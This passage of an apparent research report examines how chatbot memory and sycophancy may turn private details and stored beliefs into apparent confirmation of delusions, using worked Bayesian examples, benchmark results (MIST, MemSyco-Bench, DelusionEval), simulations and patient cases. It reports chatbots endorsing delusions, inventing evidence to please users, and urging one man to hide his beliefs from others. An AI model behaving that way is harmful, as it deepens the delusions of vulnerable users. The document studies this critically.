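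The two accounts differ on when a chatbot user is most at risk. If the problem is haste, the first few strange replies matter most, and getting the person to wait for more information should help. If the problem is that the person gives early beliefs too much weight, more information may do little once they have settled on an interpretation, so they need an ordinary explanation before then.

### When a coincidence is evidence

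Participants in the beads task are told that there are exactly two jars and what is in them. In ordinary life, people have to think of possible explanations themselves and judge how plausible each is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, apply the same rule to this problem. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to a person's current beliefs about causes, but not necessarily strongly enough to convince them, because the alternative was so implausible to begin with.

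A coincidence has to be more than improbable. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, a New York State lottery drew the numbers 9-1-1. The probability was 1 in 1,000, the same as for 4-7-2, which nobody would have noticed. The numbers were striking because they suggested another explanation, such as tampering, and the lottery authorities opened an internal investigation.

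Coin tosses show how a coincidence can become good evidence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a coin always lands heads. Five heads in a row are 32 times as probable with such a coin as with a fair one, but the odds are still about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as probable, which brings the odds to about even and makes it reasonable to check the coin.

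Griffiths and Tenenbaum give two cases from London. In 1854 the physician John Snow noticed that cholera deaths clustered around one water pump, and he correctly blamed the pump. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters, with too many in the poorer areas. R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and found that the 537 bombs that fell there were spread across the squares as chance would predict.

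In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiments, people judged the strength of coincidences quite accurately. The researchers therefore think that when people reach irrational conclusions, it is usually because their prior is off, and they find a new kind of cause more plausible than they should. If the prior is reasonable, a few events can be enough to justify a conclusion. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) describes how the astronomer Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken similar paths about 76 years apart. He concluded from these three observations that they were the same comet, which came back in 1758 as he had predicted. The woman in the beekeeping example also has three observations, but Halley had Newton's physics, which made his explanation plausible.

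*Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011) disputes that people compare explanations at all when a coincidence strikes them. In this account, an event seems improbable because it is surprisingly simple, like a row of identical digits, and a connection to the observer makes it seem even less probable. If that is right, a reply that mentions a private detail could feel uncanny before the user looks for an explanation or thinks of any sender, which is also the order in Kapur's theory.

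### A private detail with two explanations, then three

We can apply the rule to a chatbot that mentions a private detail, using invented numbers. Suppose a user considers two explanations: the reply is a message for them, or the detail came up by chance. The user is sceptical, and gives the message a prior probability of 0.001 and chance the remaining 0.999. If the reply is a message, the probability that this detail would appear is 0.5, because a sender would want to use something the user recognizes. If only chance is involved, the probability is 0.001.

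The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500. The prior odds of 1 to 999 become 500 to 999, a probability of about 0.33. If the chatbot mentions the detail again and the user applies the same ratio, the odds rise to about 250 to 1, a probability of 0.996, so two replies are enough to make a sceptical person nearly certain.

This user went wrong because the true explanation was not among those they considered. They were not hasty in the sense of the beads task, and they did the arithmetic correctly. They also did not find the idea of a message too plausible at the start, which is the mistake Griffiths and Tenenbaum have in mind.

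Now add the explanation that the system stored the detail. Give it a prior of 0.5, taken from chance, which falls to 0.499, and suppose that a system with the detail in memory has a probability of 0.5 of using it in a given reply. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the detail gives

- **message:** 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- **memory:** 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- **chance:** 0.499 × 0.001 = 0.000499

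The probability that someone is sending a message is 0.0005 / 0.251, or about 0.002. Further mentions keep it at about 0.002, because each one is equally probable whether the system stored the detail or someone is sending a message. The odds between those two explanations therefore stay at 500 to 1 in favour of memory. The probability of a message rose from 0.001 only because chance became a less probable explanation.

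Even if the user started with a probability of only 0.01, instead of 0.5, that the chatbot has a memory, their belief in a message would never rise above about 0.09. The harm comes from giving memory no probability at all, because no later evidence can raise a prior of zero.

People could fail to consider memory as an explanation for a detail the chatbot mentions because they have forgotten sharing it, or because it is missing from the chatbot's list of saved memories. Some may never look for another explanation. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* proposes that people with delusions judge strange or ambiguous information quickly, without properly considering the alternatives. The beads task can't test whether people fail to think of alternatives, because the researcher supplies them all. Researchers could test this by showing people a recalled detail, asking them to write down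 every explanation they can think of, and only then asking how likely each one is. If failing to think of memory matters more than haste, showing users where a detail came from should help both hasty and cautious people.

### When a sender seems likelier than a database to choose the detail

The protection in this calculation depends on the reply being as likely if it came from memory as if it came from a sender, and a user may not believe that it is. The woman's chatbot has also stored that she is vegetarian and lives in Leeds, so she may ask why it mentioned the bees instead. If she imagines that the software picks one of ten stored details at random, she would still put the chance of a given reply using any detail at 0.5, but the chance of it mentioning the bees at only 0.05, whereas she feels her father would have mentioned them half the time.

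Each mention is now ten times as likely if her father is sending it as it would be if the software picked it. The table shows her belief in a message after each mention, alongside the results of the two earlier calculations.

| Mentions of the detail | Memory left out | Memory included | Memory included, but a sender ten times likelier to choose this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
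| One | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Three | Above 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Four | Above 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Knowing about the memory has slowed her down, but she still reaches 0.95 after four mentions. A user can understand that the chatbot stores details and still become convinced if the choice or timing of a detail seems too apt for software. She would find a reply about the bees harder to dismiss if it came on her father's birthday than if it came a week later.

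Her figure of 0.05 is probably too low, because the software doesn't choose at random. It may most often pick the kind of detail that seems too meaningful for a database to have picked. In a design that looks for stored statements with a similar meaning, a question about candles is much more likely to bring up bees than Leeds. Pulipaka and colleagues also noticed that personal and emotional memories leaked into replies more often than neutral ones, although their test samples may have encouraged this.

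Her figure of 0.5 for her father is probably too high, because she chose it after seeing the reply. If she had written down beforehand what he might mention, the list could have included his old smoker, a song or a family nickname, and she might have given bees 0.1. The ratio would then be 2 instead of 10, and four mentions would raise her belief in a message to only 0.03. When a sender could have said anything, assuming he sent a message doesn't make any particular content likely, and people can easily miss this once they know what the "message" was.

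The chatbot would give the same replies whether her father was working through the database or it was using an ordinary memory, so the replies are no evidence for or against his involvement. The probability that he is involved should not change, however often the bees come up.

### Several replies from one disclosure

The user made another mistake in the second step of the first calculation by multiplying the odds by 500 for each mention. This is correct only if the mentions are independent, meaning that, whichever explanation is true, one mention doesn't make the next more likely. Mentions that all come from a single stored note are not independent.

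Suppose the woman asks for a business name in October, a slogan the next day and a colour scheme at the weekend. The chatbot suggests a name with a bee in it, then a line about the hive, then honey yellow. All three replies draw on one note, which the software saved when she mentioned her father's bees and added to the prompt each time. They feel like three separate signs because they look different and come on different days. If she treats them as independent and doesn't consider the chatbot's memory, the odds in favour of a message reach about 125,000 to 1.

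She could avoid most of this without knowing anything about memory. She would only need to notice that whatever made the chatbot mention bees the first time, even an unexplained quirk, would probably make it do so again. The second and third replies would then be about as likely without a sender as with one, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and her belief would stay at 0.33, which is high for such a strange idea but far from certain.

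People make allowances for the shared source when three newspapers print the same agency report. This is harder with a chatbot, which rewords a detail each time it repeats it and, unlike the newspapers, usually doesn't credit a source. Replies within a single conversation are even less independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from. A user can also mistake the chatbot's repetition of their own belief for new evidence, which may be more harmful than double counting a fact.

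A chatbot's memory could affect people prone to psychosis more than others if they more often count repeated information as new, but the beads task doesn't measure this either. Researchers could adapt the task by sometimes showing a bead again, after telling participants that it is the same one. A participant who becomes surer each time they see that bead would be making the same mistake as the woman.

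### The van and the headline

The chatbot's memory explains the business name but not the bee on the van or the headline about hives. Those two sightings should count as weak evidence that her father is sending signs. Suppose she would notice bees somewhere on one afternoon in five by chance, and on one in two if he were sending signs. Each sighting then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, and the two together have a ratio of 6.25.

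How much the two sightings raise her belief in a message depends on what the chatbot said and how she explained it. If the chatbot had never mentioned bees, her belief would rise from 0.001 to about 0.006. If it had mentioned them and she had considered its memory as a possible explanation, her belief would rise from 0.002 to about 0.012. If she had left memory out, her belief would already be 0.33, and the same van and headline would raise it to about 0.76.

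This calculation suggests how correctly sensing that a reply is about her could affect what she makes of a van, which is the hardest part of the hypothesis to explain. If the reply makes a sender seem likely, weak coincidences elsewhere become more convincing. The calculation does not require aberrant salience or any bias towards oneself, although either could make her notice more bees or give each one more weight. It also implies that the spread should be much weaker in people who think of the memory explanation straight away. Nobody has tested this, and the size of the effect depends on invented numbers.

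Even if she thinks of the memory explanation, she can still count selectively. An afternoon without a bee is also evidence. It has a probability of 0.5 if her father is sending signs and 0.8 if he isn't, so it should reduce the odds that he is to about five-eighths of what they were. Two such afternoons cancel out one sighting. But people seldom notice that they haven't seen a bee, and if she counts only the sightings, ten of them will raise her estimate of the probability that he is sending signs from 0.002 to 0.95.

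## How a stored belief comes back as confirmation

In the beekeeping example so far, the chatbot has stored only facts about the woman, such as that her father kept bees. Now that she is convinced he is sending her signs, she may well tell the chatbot so. It can then store the belief too and use it in replies to questions that have nothing to do with signs.

### One belief, stored and returned

Suppose she writes that the bees must be from her father. The chatbot answers gently that grieving people often notice reminders, and that a bee is a popular logo. She admits this may be so, but says there have been too many bees. The memory software then writes one line: "User believes her late father communicates with her through bees." It leaves out the chatbot's doubts and her admission.

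Three weeks later she starts a new conversation and asks whether to sell her father's old smoker. The software adds the stored line to her question, and the chatbot suggests keeping the smoker because it is part of how her father stays in touch. She has not mentioned signs in this conversation, so the chatbot seems to have reached the same conclusion independently. She replies that she is now certain, and the software stores that too.

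She mistakes her own remark from three weeks earlier for a second opinion. People who start a rumour and hear it back from a neighbour a month later can make the same mistake. The chatbot's advice, like the earlier replies about bees, is not evidence that her father is sending signs.

The loop breaks if the software stores her doubts along with the belief, if the stored line doesn't affect the model's reply, or if she remembers telling the chatbot about the belief. Only the last depends on her, and researchers have tested the other two on models.

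### The same conversation with and without memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests), built from 398 multiple-choice questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with one action that most people consider right and one they consider wrong. For each question, a language model invented a plausible misconception or moral view that would lead someone to the wrong answer. In a short conversation, two copies of a model then played a user who insisted on this view and an assistant who politely corrected it.

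Afterwards, the model under test answered the original question. It received either the question alone, the question after the full conversation, or the question with only the statements that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. Bensal and colleagues tried three such systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They measured

sycophancy rate = (correct answers that changed to the user's wrong answer) / (all answers that were correct without any context)

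For example, if a model gets 190 of the 200 dilemmas right without the stored statements, and switches to the user's answer on 78 of those 190 when given the statements, the rate is 41%. Dilemmas it gets wrong without the statements don't count. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
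| Statements from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Statements from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Statements from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

With Mem0, GPT-5.2 answered 55.7% of the dilemmas correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mem0 had supplied little more than one statement per question. The four other models also gave in more often on the dilemmas when they had stored statements instead of the conversation. With Mem0, the rate of giving in rose from 1.6% to 40.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 16.2% to 69.8% for Kimi K2.5.

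Some of the stored statements look much like the invented line about the bees. In one dilemma, a mother loading her baby into the car thinks she smells a dirty nappy. In the earlier conversation, the user had conceded that changing a nappy promptly is good for a baby's skin, but argued that a short delay did no harm. Mem0 stored that the user thought it was fine to wait if the baby wasn't upset, and left out the concession. The model then switched to the wrong answer. In another case, Zep stored that "friends often enjoy being generous toward the user when they are drunk", without recording that this was the user's opinion. If a system stored the woman's belief without that attribution, later prompts would present her father's signs as fact.

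### Why the correction gets lost

Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant responded to the misconception. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 gave in on 43.7% of the dilemmas when the assistant had agreed with the user throughout, and on nearly as many, 42.1%, when it had firmly contradicted them. With Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's statements, the rate was 24.8% after agreement and 15.7% after contradiction. Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main cause, because it keeps the user's misconception and discards the correction.

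Discarded corrections can't be the whole explanation. When the assistant had agreed with everything, there was no correction to discard, yet the rate was 43.7% with Mem0 and only 15.5% with the full conversation. The way the software presents the text also seems to matter. When Bensal and colleagues instead put the complete conversation into the kind of prompt that normally contains memories, the rate on the dilemmas rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. Models may treat text presented as a memory as more settled than a remark in a conversation.

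The user's own change of mind had a much stronger effect than the assistant's objections. When the user accepted the correction and restated the right view, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. This should protect people with ordinary misconceptions, and perhaps those with an idea of reference they still doubt and are willing to take back. It won't help people with a delusion of reference, because they are unlikely to take the belief back.

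Memory could also steer models towards the truth. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, the stored statements corrected 72–87% of the model's answers to the dilemmas, depending on the system. The software makes later answers lean towards whatever the user said, whether or not it was true.

It is hard to tell whether the rate for the belief about the bees would be closer to 3.5% or 41.2%, the two rates for GPT-5.2 with Mem0. That belief is a factual claim, like the scientific misconceptions, but the model has no textbook answer to check it against. It is also personal, so a model might defer to it, as it may have done with the moral views. The high failure rates for stored beliefs in PersistBench suggest the higher figure, although those beliefs were unusually strong.

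The MIST conversations were invented and mostly expressed everyday views about nappies, parties and drinking with friends. Human raters found 76% of the moral conversations at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of real ones. The three memory systems are products for software developers and were tested in March 2026 with their default settings, so ChatGPT's memory may behave differently. The models also had to choose between fixed answers, whereas a chatbot asked about the smoker could mention the belief without endorsing it.

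### When the user no longer believes it

In MIST, users who changed their minds did so within the same conversation, so the memory system could process both statements together. A person recovering from psychosis might take months to change their mind, and by then the store would contain the old belief and a newer statement that contradicts it.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) tests models on conflicts of this kind. While most earlier benchmarks test whether the software finds the right memories, this one tests whether the model uses them appropriately, which for some questions means ignoring them. For example, a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is.

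Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems with two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On factual questions, DeepSeek's sycophancy rate was 18.7% without memory and 32.0% to 42.7% with the seven systems. With the complete past dialogue it was 32.7%, no better than with the best memory system. The result in MIST was very different, probably because its conversations contained corrections that a model could still read in the full text. In MemSyco-Bench, users' beliefs appear in passing as habits or memories, so the dialogue may contain little to correct them.

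In one task, the user had changed a preference, and the model had to follow the new one. A memory system called A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but Qwen answered correctly in only about 24% of these. With Mem0, another memory system, Qwen was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and DeepSeek did much better, getting 73% right with A-Mem. Even so, someone who tells a chatbot that they no longer believe in the signs can't assume that it will stop referring to them. Nobody has tested this with beliefs that people held during a psychotic episode.

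A user who has doubts might ask the chatbot whether it is sure. When Xiang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" after DeepSeek's answers, its average score across the tasks fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how it received the past conversations. They think the question reinforces answers that memory has already influenced. But the scores fell furthest, by up to 46 points, in a task where the model was supposed to use the memory, which looks more like a model abandoning good answers when challenged. Under either explanation, the woman would learn little by asking.

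### Simulating the exchange

MIST and MemSyco-Bench measure how a stored belief affects an answer, but not how the answer affects the person who reads it. Two groups have used simulated users to study both effects.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs, much as people do in *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people come to share. In their simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. The user began each conversation by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

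Dohnány and colleagues then calculated how well each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message. In simplified form, the equation for the user is

user's next rating = a × user's last rating + b × chatbot's last rating

where b measures the chatbot's influence. In 300 conversations of ten turns, b was 0.374. The matching figure for the user's influence on the chatbot was 0.450, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Since each influenced the other, a small rise on either side could come back and grow.

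The same model played the user, the chatbot and the judge, so the results are better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people. The researchers also told the chatbot to respond in one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia, and this must have produced part of the effect. They mention memory stores as one source of personal information for a chatbot, but the simulation had no memory between conversations.

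### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user has to reason badly to spiral into delusion. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. She starts undecided, giving the claim a probability of 0.5.

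In each round she states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are safe, she says they are safe 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one of them. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. The symbol π is the proportion of replies that are sycophantic.

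The user believes that every reply is impartial. Each piece of evidence is 1.5 times as probable under one answer as under the other, so she calculates

new odds = old odds × 1.5

when a reply supports an answer, and divides by 1.5 when it contradicts it. From even odds, she needs 12 more replies for an answer than against it to become 99% certain. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever became 99% certain of the false answer.

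An impartial chatbot misled hardly any users. The proportion misled rose with the share of sycophantic replies. It was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. A chatbot that made false claims at random misled fewer users than one that chose them to please. Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped, because it could then select evidence but not invent it. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but neither measure removed the effect completely.

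The simulated user has no vulnerability to psychosis, doesn't jump to conclusions and is considering a single yes-or-no question. Real users could do better because they can ask a friend or stop chatting, but they could also do worse because they reason less well. The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without faulty reasoning, but not how often spirals occur.

The chatbot in this model has no memory. It supports whatever the user said in that round, so when she voices doubt, it supports the doubt. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate a chatbot that stores her first opinion and keeps supporting it, but the result follows from their rules. If every reply is sycophantic and her first opinion is false, she has about a 74% chance of becoming certain of it under the original rules. If the chatbot stored that opinion, she would always become certain of it after 12 replies, because her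 later doubts would not change what the chatbot supports. This is an extreme case, since real memory systems can update what they store.

### Nineteen people's conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for mutual influence between users and chatbots in real conversations. Nineteen people donated 390,447 messages. Most of the donors came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

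The statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For a chatbot's message it is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + push from the user's earlier messages + push from the chatbot's own earlier messages

and the equation for a user's message has the same form. Each push is a strength multiplied by the influence that remains from earlier messages, which follows the rule

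influence now = decay × (influence before + number of new delusional messages)

where the decay is a number between 0 and 1. Mehta and colleagues estimated a strength and a half-life for each of the four possible paths. The half-life is the number of messages, counting only those of the side being influenced, after which half the influence has gone.

| Path | Strength | Half-life | Average push (log-odds) |
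|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Delusional messages from users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages had the largest effect on average, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. We used the published averages to estimate the chance that a chatbot message endorses a delusion. With nothing delusional before it, the chance is about 7%. Right after a delusional message from the user, it is 21%, but it falls to 9% by the chatbot's next message. If the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion five times in a row, the chance is about 60%, even if the user has sent no delusional messages.

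When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, their model fitted the conversations much worse. They take this as evidence that the chatbots influenced the users and did not merely echo them. This doesn't show causation, because something outside the model could have affected both the user and the chatbot. For instance, if a user kept returning to the same delusional topic, the chatbot's messages would resemble each other without one having caused the next. The labels may also exaggerate how consistent the messages were, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages along with each one. When it labelled a user's message as delusional, the label matched the majority view of three human raters only about two-thirds of the time. Because all 19 people had been through severe episodes, the strength of these influences may be quite different in other users.

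The model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so nothing a chatbot wrote on Monday can affect what it writes in a new conversation on Tuesday. This is the model's main limitation for the question of memory. With persistent memory, earlier conversations could affect later ones, but Mehta and colleagues did not estimate by how much.

### Longer conversations and newer models

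If chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, a longer history of delusional conversation should make their replies worse. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DelusionEval* by replaying real conversations to newer models. They selected 589 histories, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. The data seem to overlap heavily with those of Mehta and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

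For each of the user's messages, the model under test read the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model scored the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or telling users that their ideas have grand significance. The test then returned to the original conversation for the next message, so a model's good replies couldn't improve what followed.

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies. When Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of the history, the rate rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 messages added. The increase remained when they allowed for how often the original chatbot had behaved this way, so copying that chatbot's replies doesn't seem to explain all of the increase.

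Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in about half, and GPT-5.4 in far fewer. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64.1% compared with 56.0%), and a version of Grok 4.20 reached about 70%. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user or similar feelings twice as often as its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference to GPT-5.4. These rates come from conversations chosen because they had gone wrong, and ordinary users would see far lower ones.

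None of the models in the test had a memory system, which may partly explain why they showed far less delusional behaviour than the chatbots in the original conversations. GPT-4o's rate was 50.3% in the test, compared with 86.2% in the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked the histories for their harmful replies, and a second attempt at a bad reply is usually better. They add that the original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories from other conversations, which the test left out. Their figures may be too low for chatbots in everyday use.

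Nobody can say how much of that 36-point difference is due to memory, and it may be none. A low score on DelusionEval doesn't show that a model is safe with memory switched on. In MIST, GPT-5.2 rarely gave in to the user's moral views when it had the full conversation, but did so in about two out of five dilemmas with Mem0. Moore and colleagues could test the effect of memory with data they already have, by extracting memories from a person's earlier conversations and replaying the later ones with and without those memories.

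### An amplified belief or a shared one

Augustin and colleagues call the process an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced it. They suggest that three chatbot tendencies combine to drive it. In linguistic alignment, the chatbot adopts the user's words and sentence patterns. In hyperpersonalized generation, it produces new material from the user's ideas and history. In sycophancy, it approves of those ideas without testing them against reality. If the woman calls the bees "visits", the chatbot will call them visits too, suggest that the honey in a neighbour's gift was another one, and tell her she is right to trust her feelings.

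Memory would contribute mainly by giving the chatbot more of her personal history to build on. Augustin and colleagues put more emphasis on the length of conversations, which can go on for as long as the user likes because a chatbot never gets tired or irritated. They present the spiral as a hypothesis. There is some evidence for each of the three tendencies, but no study has shown that they combine to produce delusions. Augustin and colleagues also think the comparison with *folie à deux* is only a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs of its own and doesn't pass on a finished delusion as a dominant partner would.

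In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, disagrees that the delusion belongs to the user alone. Osler starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps important information in a notebook. They argue that when he looks up a museum's address in it, the notebook is part of his memory.

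According to Osler, a tool is more closely integrated into someone's thinking the more they trust it, the longer they rely on it and the more personalized it is. A chatbot with memory is more personalized than one without, and it can stay that way for years. Unlike a notebook, it also answers, so the user can feel that someone else shares the belief. Osler argues that this combination of tool and companion can give rise to delusions that extend across the person and the machine.

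Osler compares this with a long-married couple remembering an event together. Each adds details and corrects the other, and when they agree, both become surer that it happened that way. But both spouses were there, so each has some independent knowledge of the event. The chatbot knows about the woman's signs only from her, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

The two accounts suggest different effects if she turns memory off. If the chatbot only amplifies her belief, the belief should then grow more slowly, but what she already believes could stay as firm as before. If the stored record is part of how she holds the belief, losing it might weaken the belief immediately, or leave her as lost as Otto would be without his notebook. Osler does not make this prediction, and the theory mainly describes such cases. The amplification spiral is easier to test, because researchers can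 switch each of the three tendencies on or off in a model and measure what changes.

### Does memory add anything?

A sceptic could argue that chatbot memory isn't needed to explain AI-associated delusions. In the simulations by Dohnány and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues, beliefs grew within a single conversation. A user who keeps one conversation open for weeks gives the model far more of their thinking than a few saved memories would. Users also remember their own beliefs between conversations. If the woman opens every new conversation by describing the latest sign, ordinary sycophancy is enough to keep confirming her belief.

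MIST is the best evidence that memory adds something, because it compared the same model on the same questions after the same conversations, changing only the form of the history. But it measured models' answers, and no experiment has measured whether a reply based on a stored belief makes anyone more convinced of it.

If a stored belief does come back as confirmation, the reason may be that it doesn't fade. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a delusional message from a chatbot loses about 94% of its influence on the chatbot after the chatbot sends ten more messages, unless new delusional messages renew it. Starting a new conversation removes the rest. But a line stored in memory can return in full every time the software selects it, so a user who starts a new conversation to get an unbiased answer may not get one.

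Memory also makes the chatbot's agreement look independent. If the woman writes that her father is sending her signs and asks whether the chatbot agrees, she can tell that she prompted the answer. But if she asks about selling the smoker and the reply mentions the signs, she can't see what prompted the mention. For someone prone to ideas of reference, a message that seems unprompted may be more disturbing than flattery.

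Memory should therefore matter least for a person who spends all day in one conversation about the signs, and most for someone who is half convinced, has many short conversations and doesn't always mention the belief. People who become deluded do seem to start new conversations often. A collection of chat logs that Augustin and colleagues cite contains 4,761 conversations from 19 users, or about 250 each. Researchers with access to such logs could count the conversations in which the chatbot brings up the delusion before the user does. Without memory or a standing instruction from the user, this should almost never happen.

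## What cases, chat logs and medical records show

Evidence about how chatbots affect people's beliefs comes mainly from patient cases, donated chat logs and medical records. The case closest to this report's hypothesis is that of a Danish man in his twenties who believed that politicians were calling on him through the news.

### The man who uploaded his diary

Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, but he was under unusual strain. He was finishing a master's thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. Parts of the answer resonated with him. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told a Danish newspaper.

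He began writing to ChatGPT far more, and over about four weeks he developed a system of beliefs. He believed he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe, which he and the chatbot called "the Herd". He also believed he would predict the stock market and so help Europe withstand the US tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them with world events, and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him.

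A few days before his admission, he sensed that something major was about to happen on the markets. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. Then he contacted several prominent politicians because he thought they were using the media to ask for his help. His family took him to hospital, where he likened himself to Winston Churchill. Doctors detained him and gave him a sedative against his will. He left on the fifth day because he knew what to say to get discharged, though by his own later account he was still psychotic. He never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Three weeks later the delusions had gone, and after seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

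He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it continued to confirm his beliefs. The staff paid little attention to this. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log, saw how grandiose the beliefs had been, and settled on a diagnosis of a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The patient is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. The psychiatrists who published his case in August 2026 agree, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The article may have changed how he saw his illness, but the log records what the chatbot wrote at the time.

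### How well his case fits the hypothesis

The man took ordinary news coverage as a message to himself, which is a delusion of communication. This illustrates step 3 of the hypothesis, in which the feeling of being addressed spreads beyond the chat. His case also resembles steps 1 and 2, because ChatGPT's replies drew on his diary and affected him strongly. However, ChatGPT helped connect his ideas with world events, whereas the woman in the beekeeping example notices the van on her own.

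Step 4 fits less well, because his beliefs grew over weeks and nothing in the published account suggests that a few coincidences convinced him. Step 5 fits in part. ChatGPT did repeat his beliefs back to him as confirmation, but ordinary sycophancy within one conversation could have caused this without any stored record.

Uploading a diary personalizes a chatbot, but the model can use the text in that conversation without any memory across chats. He contacted the journalist within the same year as his illness, so he uploaded the diary in about March 2025 or earlier, probably before ChatGPT's newest memory feature let it refer to all past chats. Memory might have carried the diary or the Herd into later conversations, and his psychiatrists could check the log for this.

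He also knew exactly where the personal details came from and still felt known, so a person can react strongly even when the source isn't hidden.

### Other patients and users

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who more closely resembles the woman in the beekeeping example. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression and anxiety, and took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him. It told her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in hospital, convinced that she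 could communicate with him and that ChatGPT was testing her.

Ms. A came to the chatbot already thinking that her brother had left something for her to find, which is close to an idea of reference. Memory could not have contributed much to this first episode, because she had never used chatbots before and the software had few past conversations to draw on. She had worked with language models and understood them well, but this general technical knowledge did not protect her.

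The belief came back three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so its role may have been more coincidental than causal. The chatbot could have drawn on months of earlier conversations by then, but they don't discuss its memory.

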